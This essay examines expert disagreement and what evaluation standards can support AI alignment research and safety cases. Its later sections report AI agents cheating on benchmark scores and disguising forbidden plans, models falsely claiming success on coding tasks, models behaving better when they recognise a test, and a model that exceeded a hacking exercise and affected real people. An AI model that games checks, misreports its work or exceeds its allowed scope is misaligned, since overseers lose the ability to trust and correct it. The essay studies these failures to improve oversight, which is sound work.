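Suppose the assumptions that experts in a field share are helpful for 75% of its questions and misleading for the rest. Each expert is right 80% of the time on questions where the assumptions help and 20% of the time on the others. A single expert is then right on 65% of all questions, and the majority of five experts is right on 72%. The majority of a very large group is right on nearly all the questions where the assumptions help and wrong on nearly all the others, so adding more experts never raises accuracy above 75%.

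Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a more general theorem of this kind, in which large groups are fallible but still do better than small ones. This supports part of what Arvan and colleagues propose, because five reviewers can be better than three. Once a panel is fairly large, though, a funder would gain more by finding judges whose mistakes have different causes than by adding more judges from the same department.

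### Equally competent and divided

In *Scepticism about Philosophy*, Jason Brennan uses disagreement as evidence against philosophy. He imagines an agnostic who wants true philosophical beliefs but equally wants to avoid false ones. He argues that she has no good reason to take up philosophy, because it would more likely than not lead her to false beliefs.

For example, suppose that of 100 experts on a question, 40 accept answer A, 35 accept B and 25 accept C.

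1. The experts are equally competent, as far as anyone can tell. They know the same literature and reason equally well.
2. A, B and C are incompatible, so at most one of them is true.
3. At most 40 of the experts are therefore right, and their average accuracy is at most 40%.
4. A newcomer who acquires the same competence has no reason to expect to do better than the people who already have it.
5. So she can't rely on that competence to lead her to the truth about this question.

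The 40% is the best case. If B is true, the average is 35%, and if all three answers are false, it is zero. A newcomer who is sure that one of the three answers is true, and considers them equally likely, should expect a randomly chosen expert to be right one time in three, which is no better than picking an answer at random.

The experts in the example agree about who is competent, but the competent ones disagree about the answer, so competence can't be enough to find it. Anyone who argues that we should trust good philosophers' conclusions because philosophers recognise who is good has to explain why good philosophers reach different conclusions.

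The ceiling applies to the average expert, but not necessarily to the group. Goodin and Estlund explain that when a large group chooses among several options, the most popular one is probably right if each voter is more likely to choose the truth than any particular error. In the invented case, suppose each expert independently has a 40% chance of choosing the truth and 35% and 25% chances of choosing the two errors. The truth would get the most votes about 70% of the time with a hundred experts, and more than 95% of the time with a thousand.

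Even when experts are divided, their most popular answer can be right, but the same split could also arise if they were drawn to a popular error. Their average accuracy would be 40% in the first case and at most 35% in the second, and it is impossible to tell from the votes alone which case holds.

### Replies to the sceptic

The blog post *unreliable philosophy* (2012) questions whether we should assess the reliability of philosophy as a whole. An average can hide large differences in reliability. If A is true, the 40 experts who accept it are all right about this question, even if the other experts are wrong. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers similarly allows that individuals and whole schools may have converged on the truth, and on his more optimistic days he can believe that he has done so himself.

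A newcomer will find it hard to identify the successful group without already knowing the answer, since each group will recommend itself. Trusting specialists may not solve this, because they may have chosen their specialism for what they already believed, as theists in the philosophy of religion perhaps did. A good record on other questions would help, but philosophers have too few questions with known answers to test people on.

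Some other replies come from the debate about peer disagreement, which concerns what you should believe when someone as capable and well informed as you disagrees with you. As Arvan and colleagues note, Adam Elga and David Christensen are among those who have defended averaging the two opinions. If each of the 100 experts had been certain of her own answer and they all averaged their opinions, they would all end up only 40% confident in A, and none of them would still believe A, B or C.

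Van Inwagen resists this kind of conclusion. Brennan quotes him as saying that anyone who doesn't want to be a philosophical sceptic must accept that a belief can be justified even though equally qualified philosophers reject it. Nicholas Rescher offers one explanation of how it could be justified. He thinks that it is rational to accept the theory that best serves one's cognitive values, and that reasonable people can weigh those values differently.

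Brennan answers that these defences may show that a philosopher needn't give up her beliefs, but they don't give an agnostic any reason to acquire some. This seems right. If the defenders of A may reasonably keep their belief, so may the defenders of B and C, and someone who holds none of the three beliefs still has no reason to adopt one.

Critics also object that the sceptic uses philosophy to argue against philosophy. Brennan replies that philosophical methods might work on a few issues, such as probability and what makes someone an epistemic peer, and that he needs only those. This reply only partly succeeds, because philosophers disagree about peer disagreement too. But the 40% ceiling is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on how that debate turns out.

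Another objection is that scientists also disagree more than their textbooks suggest. Kuhn thought the apparent unity of science was largely a myth. Even if he was right, that would make science look worse without making philosophers more accurate.

*Unreliable philosophy* also raises the possibility that there is no better alternative to doing philosophy as well as we can. The agnostic can suspend judgment instead. But a legislator who must vote on assisted dying doesn't have that option, and for her a method that is right 40% of the time is better than one that is right 33% of the time. She would still need a reason to think philosophy offers even that small advantage.

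Disagreement is also weaker evidence about whether a field has made progress than about what an outsider can know. Dellsen, Lawler and Norton, in *How Would Disagreement Undermine Progress*, point out that a field can make progress without anyone being able to tell. If a philosophical view is true and the number of philosophers who hold it has grown from 20 to 40, philosophers have moved closer to the truth, even though no neutral observer can confirm it.

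### One valid argument, two lessons

Experts who disagree about an answer may still agree that an argument is valid, but that agreement doesn't settle the answer. Validity only rules out accepting all the premises while rejecting the conclusion, so someone who rejects the conclusion can reject a premise too. Philosophers say that one man's modus ponens is another man's modus tollens. Modus ponens is reasoning from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q", and modus tollens is reasoning from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P".

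The debate about skepticism provides a standard example:

1. If I know that I have hands, I can know that I am not merely dreaming them.
2. I can't know that I am not merely dreaming them.
3. So I don't know that I have hands.

A skeptic accepts both premises and therefore the conclusion. G. E. Moore was more certain that he knew he had hands than he was of any philosophical premise, so he would reject the second premise. Other philosophers reject the first. All of them can agree that the argument is valid. An excellent referee couldn't help them choose, because they disagree about how plausible the premises and the conclusion seem.

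In a valid argument with two premises, the probability that the conclusion is false can't be greater than the sum of the probabilities that each premise is false. A reader who gives each premise a 95% chance of being true must therefore give the conclusion at least 90%. But a reader who remains 90% sure that the conclusion is false, and gives the first premise at least 95%, must give the second premise no more than 15%. Both readers are consistent and have learned something from the argument.

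*Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* describes the second reader's method as common practice. Chalmers says that philosophers who face an argument against their own view sometimes assume its conclusion is false and work backwards to find a premise they can deny. Smith takes this as a sign of motivated reasoning. It can be, but it is also the right response to a clever proof that 1 equals 2. It becomes a fault when someone is more confident that the conclusion is false than her evidence justifies.

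Agreement that an argument is rigorous is useful because it shows everyone that rejecting the conclusion means rejecting at least one premise. If experts are accurate about validity, they can establish that certain views can't consistently be held together. They may well be more accurate about validity than about free will, because you can show someone an invalid step and get her to concede it. A field could therefore accumulate many reliable findings of the form "if this, then that" without settling any of its central questions.

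### Finding mistakes without agreeing

Wray defends peer review as an effective way to find mistakes, despite the low agreement among referees. A simple calculation shows that referees can often disagree and still be good at this. Suppose a paper contains a fatal error that each referee has a 40% chance of noticing, independently of the others. At least one of two referees will notice it 64% of the time, and at least one of three will 78% of the time. Yet two referees will differ on 48% of such papers, because only one of them will have seen the error.

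This way of pooling judgments differs from a vote. A majority of three referees would notice the error only 35% of the time. An editor does much better by acting when even one referee reports the error, provided she can confirm it once someone has pointed it out. Unlike Condorcet's theorem, this method doesn't require each referee to be right more than half the time. The referees do need to miss different errors, since adding more referees won't help catch an error that everyone in the field has learned to overlook.

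In 2007 Garrett Lisi, a physicist without an academic post, posted a proposed theory of everything online. Arvan and colleagues use the case as an example of open discussion, because physicists debated the theory on blogs and in further papers and agreed that it was flawed. One case can't show how often such discussion works. Referees can also fail to check proofs, as the supposed P versus NP proof and Löwe's survey of mathematics editors suggest.

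Wray's defence also applies to philosophy, but it covers less of what philosophers argue about. A referee can show an author that a step is invalid, that she has misquoted an opponent or that she has overlooked a published counterexample, and the author will usually have to agree. If the referee instead denies one of her premises, the author can reject the objection, and the editor has nothing to check.

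## Which standards alignment research can rest on

Alignment researchers run into the same impasse, but how often depends on the kind of work they are judging. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, divides research by how people can evaluate it. He hopes AI systems can do alignment research as well as the best human experts, but he thinks this will be hardest to achieve where people can't tell good research from bad.

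### Numbers, normal science and argument

In some fields, researchers can track progress with a number. Someone who trains a model to predict text, for example, can measure how well it predicts and check whether a change to the training improves the result. Carlsmith calls these "number go up" domains.

In what he calls normal science, experts ask less clear-cut questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed or whether a hypothesis fits the data. They have often come to agree on the answers, because they can run further experiments or check proofs. (By normal science he means ordinary science in general, including mathematics, not Kuhn's periods of calm between revolutions.)

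In conceptual research, such checks are of little use when people have to judge the work. Carlsmith's examples are philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political debate. People think and argue about the work but don't get to see the answer afterwards. Research is conceptual in this sense because of how people can check it, not how much abstract thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because physicists could test its predictions.

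Alignment researchers do all three kinds of work. They try to lower the rate at which models flatter users, which they can measure. They run experiments to test, for instance, whether a model that learns to write insecure code also misbehaves in other ways. And they describe dangers that no existing system poses, propose methods that nobody can test yet, and write safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough for some use). Carlsmith considers safety cases at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk.

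He expects evaluation to be weakest in conceptual research because people have disagreed so widely and persistently in fields that depend on it. He accepts that philosophers often agree reasonably well about which work is of top quality. He also points out that evaluators don't need to identify the truth to get expert-level research out of an AI system, only to recognise work of that level. But the remaining disagreement worries him. He asks who should decide what counts as expert-level work in alignment, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, without finding out who was right.

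The measurements support part of this worry. The LMCA raters agreed well on short critiques, but safety researchers comparing whole proposals agreed about as often as they would by chance, except when they were very confident.

Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first and using it to improve the evaluation of the rest. For example, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who can't spot them, and test whether AI systems help those people judge the arguments better. This would show whether a method of evaluation works on known mistakes, but it would show less about mistakes that the experimenters can't recognise.

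### When a benchmark score is the standard

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten alignment failures that benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier work, proposed ways of training a small open model, and tried them out for up to 48 hours. A separate program scored the results.

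The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed across three to five benchmarks, so they couldn't succeed by neglecting one of them. Closing 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks gives a geometric mean of 0.40, while closing 60% on two and none on the third gives zero, even though the ordinary average is 0.40 in both cases. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

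On all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvements held on larger models and, for almost every failure, in open-ended conversations with an automated auditor. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was unequal, since the human researchers had up to eight hours and one attempt, while each agent result was the best of about 150.

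No panel of experts had to decide whether any of these methods was rigorous or promising, but people still had to judge whether the benchmarks measured the right thing. A sycophancy score, for example, is useful only if models that do well on it also flatter real users less. When the agents worked on just one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the main experiments used several.

Agents can also cheat when their work is judged by a numerical score. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Agents mostly resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, but some copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Chen and colleagues excluded all of these attempts and warn that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

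### How careful evaluators can be misled

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, argue that automated alignment research could mislead people even if they check it carefully and no AI system is trying to deceive them. They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from fuzzy ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. Anyone can see whether a photograph shows a bus, for example, even if they can't define a bus. In fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, human judgment is systematically flawed, so reviewers could all agree on a wrong answer.

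They think that two such tasks are unavoidable when people assess whether a new AI system is safe:

- Researchers can't put a powerful system in a position to cause a catastrophe and see what happens. They have to measure something else, such as its honesty in tests, and judge how much the result shows about its behaviour elsewhere.
- They then have to combine many results whose possible errors are related.

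Suppose ten papers each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the chances are independent, all ten will be misleading about once in ten million cases. But suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models acquire their character, and all are misleading if that theory is wrong. If the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are misleading is at least 10%. A referee could find no mistake in any paper's reasoning and still contribute to a disastrous overall assessment.

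Bowkis and colleagues expect human reviewers to miss more errors in research by AI systems than in research by people. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. AI systems also make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under study that it is being tested. Copies of one model are likely to share blind spots. AI systems can also produce so much research that reviewers have to hurry, and they may eventually use arguments that no human can follow.

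In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether. They gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. But a developer who wrongly concludes that a dangerous AI system is safe may not get the chance to correct the mistake.

This argument is about what could happen. Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how often reviewers miss errors in automated alignment research. They cite evidence that models already cheat or misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. But they accept that many current errors are fairly easy to catch. The case for serious concern depends on the difficulty of finding future errors growing faster than reviewers' ability to find them.

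### Four standards for three decisions

If no benchmark or proof can settle whether research is good enough, people could adopt one of four rules:

- **Correctness:** accept the work when experts agree that its conclusion is true.
- **Rigor:** accept it when they agree that its premises, methods and evidence properly support the conclusion.
- **Importance:** accept it when they agree that much would follow if it were right.
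- **Competence:** accept it when they agree that a skilled researcher produced it.

How well each rule works depends on whether people are deciding to fund research, to build on it, or to rely on it when releasing an AI system.

| Standard | Funding | Building on it | Relying on it for a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Cannot apply before there are results | Too strict while experts remain divided | The right goal, but experts may not agree |
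| Rigor | Useful for judging the plan | Best suited, if the premises are explicit | Necessary but not enough |
| Importance | Necessary, but agreement is scarce | Helps people choose between results | No evidence of safety |
| Competence | Helps predict whether the project will succeed | Weak evidence about a single result | Not enough, especially for AI authors |

A funder has to judge importance, since a careful study of a trivial question wastes money, but waiting for experts to agree on it would be a mistake. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of recognising an important project, independently of the others. All three will recognise it only 22% of the time, so a funder who insists on unanimity will turn down 78% of important projects. Funding a project that one well-informed reviewer strongly supports makes more sense, because a disappointing grant wastes only money and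 time. The applicants' competence helps predict whether they will finish the work, although relying on reputation tends to favour people who are already well known.

For researchers who want to build on a result, rigor matters most. When an OpenAI model's algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, complexity theorists could tell which hardness results had lost their support, because the proofs stated that they assumed the hypothesis. If they had accepted those results only because leading colleagues believed the problems were hard, they would have had much more trouble knowing which to reconsider.

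A correct conclusion with poor support is also a bad foundation for research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the claim, partly because of its own tests, but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey about the model's abilities and had counted a missing answer as a "no". If METR had judged only whether the claim was correct, Anthropic would have passed. But the same kind of survey could miss a real danger in a more capable model, and Anthropic would not have learned this from METR's agreement alone.

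A developer deciding whether to release a system needs a correct estimate of its risks. If experts disagree about the risks, a correctness standard requires the developer to wait. Even if they agree, they may all be wrong. A rigor standard helps reviewers exclude arguments that don't support their conclusions, but a rigorous argument can have a false premise. A claim's importance doesn't affect whether the system is safe, but it can help reviewers decide which claims to check most thoroughly.

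Relying on competence means trusting a safety assessment because of who produced it. People often have good reason to do something like this. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts the suspect could invent such a good story. The same alibi would be weaker evidence if the suspect were more intelligent. Readers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this about an AI system, and its skill, like the suspect's intelligence, could make a bad argument more convincing. If one model writes a thousand papers, a mistaken judgment of its competence affects all of them.

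### A safety argument with a contested premise

Imagine that a developer wants to release a model on the basis of this argument:

1. In 10,000 varied tests, the model had a chance to sabotage a user's work and never did.
2. It behaves in deployment as it does in these tests.
3. So it will sabotage fewer than about 3 in 10,000 comparable tasks in deployment.

The figure in the conclusion comes from a statistical rule of thumb that if something never happens in *n* independent trials, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Five reviewers check the tests and the calculation, and all agree that the conclusion follows from the premises. They disagree about premise 2, giving it probabilities of 95%, 90%, 85%, 40% and 30%.

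Suppose they also agree that the release has a 0.1% chance of causing serious harm if premise 2 is true and a 5% chance if it is false. If *p* is the probability of premise 2, the overall risk is:

$$\text{risk} = 0.001p + 0.05(1-p)$$

The most confident reviewer puts the risk at about 0.35% and the most doubtful at about 3.5%. If the developer will accept a risk of up to 1%, the release is acceptable only if premise 2 is at least 82% likely. Three of the five reviewers think it is, so a majority vote would favour release. But the average probability across all five reviewers is 68%, which gives a risk of about 1.7%, so averaging would favour withholding it. All five agree that the argument is rigorous, but the decision still depends on how the developer combines their opinions about premise 2.

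Experts do disagree about premises like this one, because models can often tell when they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in a test environment where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark. The sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It covered only one environment, and cheating at a task is far less serious than sabotage. Still, Fable 5.2's cheating rate with the sentence would have been a poor guide to its behaviour without it.

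cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses broader evidence. Anthropic had investigators examine the internal states of a related model, Mythos 5.2, during automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, they found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected something it did. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic said little about whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reviewer can't convert the 43% into a probability for premise 2.

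People can also agree about what happened in a test and disagree about why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns hacking exercises in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Mythos 5 to retrieve data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute disagree about whether they did so because their training had improved or because they knew they were being tested. Improved training would suggest that the models will also behave better in deployment, but awareness of the test might not.

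### Real reviewers who separate rigor from agreement

METR already scores rigor separately from correctness. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its staff examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to enable a catastrophe through misaligned actions. They rated 15 claims for analytical rigor and also recorded whether they agreed with each one. The ratings combine as follows:

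| | Agree | Mostly agree | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigor sufficient | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Significant issues with rigor | 2 | 5 | 1 |

METR agreed with every claim whose support it considered sufficient. It also agreed, fully or mostly, with seven of the eight claims whose support had significant problems, including the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. One reason was that the public had been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence from outside the argument.

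The claim METR was unsure about was much like premise 2. Its reviewers accepted that Anthropic's tests had found no evidence of dangerous hidden goals, but they doubted how much this showed, because they weren't sure whether the model could have hidden such goals from the tests.

These are the joint ratings of one organisation, so they can't show how often separate reviewers would agree. The two scales are also not fully independent. METR classifies a problem with rigor as "critical" only if it makes the reviewers significantly disagree with the key conclusion, so a reviewer who already believes the conclusion may never use that rating, however weak the argument is. A form designed to measure rigor would have reviewers grade the reasoning before they considered whether the conclusion was true.

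### What reviewers can certify

In the imaginary case, the reviewers can jointly certify that the model will sabotage fewer than about 3 in 10,000 comparable tasks if it behaves in deployment as it did in the tests, but they can't certify that it is safe. They can add that they disagree about how likely it is to behave the same way, with estimates from 30% to 95%.

Such a statement is more useful to a developer than an average score. It shows which experiment would be most useful: comparing the model's behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't. It also shows how a safeguard could make the disagreement matter less. Suppose the developer adds monitoring that reduces the risk of serious harm from 5% to 1% if premise 2 is false. The overall risk is then at most 1%, whatever probability a reviewer gives the premise. All five reviewers could accept the release without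 resolving their disagreement, provided they agree that the monitoring works. That is a new premise, but it may be easier to test.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, already has some features of such a statement. It sets out the case as numbered claims and lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Reviewers can then dispute one claim without rejecting the whole case. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from models at Anthropic in mid-July had been low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early-warning threshold.

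Listing the limitations doesn't settle how much weight to give them. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of catastrophic risk due to misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited its increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity testing. It released both versions of the model, with access to Mythos 5.1 restricted, which required a judgment that a "low" risk was acceptable.

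### Premises that nobody noticed

A conditional conclusion can mislead readers if its list of conditions is incomplete. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, raised this problem in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay. An expert can usually confirm a gap that an AI system finds in a paper, but can't confirm the system's report that the paper has no gaps. Training a system to give verifiable criticisms therefore doesn't show that it will mention everything that matters.

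Wentworth thinks ordinary science has the same problem. He found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb a signalling chemical, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Repeating the experiments would probably have confirmed both. In his view, one group of scientists had measured something other than what they thought, and had never stated the assumption that misled them.

Carlsmith replied that once someone suggests this explanation, biologists can test it. He argued that, as long as AI systems aren't deliberately holding back, getting them to suggest missing considerations is much like getting them to suggest a better AI model design. Companies will want systems that are good at both, so they have a commercial reason to solve the problem. Wentworth broadly accepted the comparison with other sciences. The comparison is less reassuring for safety arguments, because a biologist who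 overlooks an assumption usually loses some time, while a developer who does so may already have released a dangerous system.

Two reviewers can estimate how many of an argument's premises they have missed, though they can't prove that a list is complete. Suppose they list the premises separately. One finds 12, the other 10, and 8 appear on both lists. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many fish live in a lake, and the same formula gives 12 × 10 / 8, or 15 premises in total. The reviewers have found 14 between them, so about one is probably missing. If only 4 premises had appeared on both lists, the estimate would be 30, of which they would have found 18.

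The formula assumes that the reviewers search independently and that every premise is equally easy to notice. If both have learned to overlook the same premise, their lists will overlap a lot and the estimate will be too low. A large overlap is therefore weak evidence that a list is complete, though a small one is still good evidence that premises are missing.

### Learning to look rigorous

A rigor standard may also stop working once developers train AI systems to satisfy it. Suppose a model writes 100 papers, 30 of which have a serious flaw. Reviewers catch 27 of the flawed papers and approve the remaining 73 papers, so about 4% of the approved papers are flawed. The developer then trains the model on the reviewers' verdicts. In 15 of the 27 cases where reviewers caught a flaw, the model learns to write a sound paper. In the other 12, it learns to make mistakes that reviewers don't notice.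 Reviewers would then approve all 100 papers, and 15% of them would be flawed.

The reviewers now approve all 100 papers, and 15% of these are flawed. The model produces 85 sound papers instead of 70, but approval has become a worse guide to quality, even though the reviewers are as careful as before. If the developer sees only the approval rate, the training will look like a complete success.

One response is to keep some checks out of the training. Carlsmith stresses that training a system on a test is very different from using it afterwards to check whether the training worked. Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents for this reason. They then used its scores to choose which methods to examine further, so they treated the separate conversational audit as the real test of those methods. They also made agents describe each method before seeing its results and had a monitor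 compare the description with the code.

A developer could similarly keep a second panel of reviewers whose verdicts are never used in training, and test that panel with deliberately flawed papers. If the second panel rejects far more papers than the first, the model has probably learned to please the first panel. If it doesn't, the result is less informative, because both panels may miss the same flaws.

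Bowkis and colleagues therefore want to train AI systems to do hard-to-supervise work well, and they discuss two approaches, both of which they consider unproven. Developers could train a system on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that its good performance carries over, but nobody can directly check whether it did. Or they could break a hard judgment into easier ones, for example by having two AI systems debate it while a person decides the point on which they differ. Experts will still disagree on some of the smaller questions, though, and somebody has to combine answers whose errors are related.

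In the meantime, stating premises explicitly offers some protection. A reviewer is more likely to question the premise "behaviour in tests carries over to deployment" if it is written on its own line than if it is left implicit.

### Weak ideas and missing checks

Another participant in the discussion of Carlsmith's essay was more pessimistic about experts in general. He argued that in biology, people with good judgment often work out the truth early from indirect evidence, then collect direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it. In his view, philosophers can't do this, so bad ideas survive. It also doesn't become common knowledge who the bad philosophers are, and they can be promoted and hire others like themselves.

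If this is right, it weakens the competence standard most. Experts in such a field might agree closely about who is good while only passing on the preferences of whoever did the hiring. We can't tell from the stable rankings of philosophy departments whether this happens, and the commenter offered no other data.

The rigor standard is less vulnerable to disagreement, because reviewers can more easily agree on whether a step is valid than on whether a disputed premise is true. But reviewers who applied it could still accept work that rests on a weak premise. Ten careful papers could all start from the same doubtful assumption about how models behave, and reviewers could pass every one.

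Carlsmith agreed that how easily people can verify an idea matters most, and replied that experiments and formal methods are among the main things that make verification easy. Some conceptual questions also become testable. Alignment researchers discussed deceptive models for years before they had any models capable enough to study, and they now run experiments on them. The question of whether behaviour in tests carries over to deployment may be becoming testable too, as peralice's small experiment suggests. Funders have a particular reason to pay for larger experiments on this question, because many safety arguments assume that the behaviour does carry over, and the evidence would bear on all of them.
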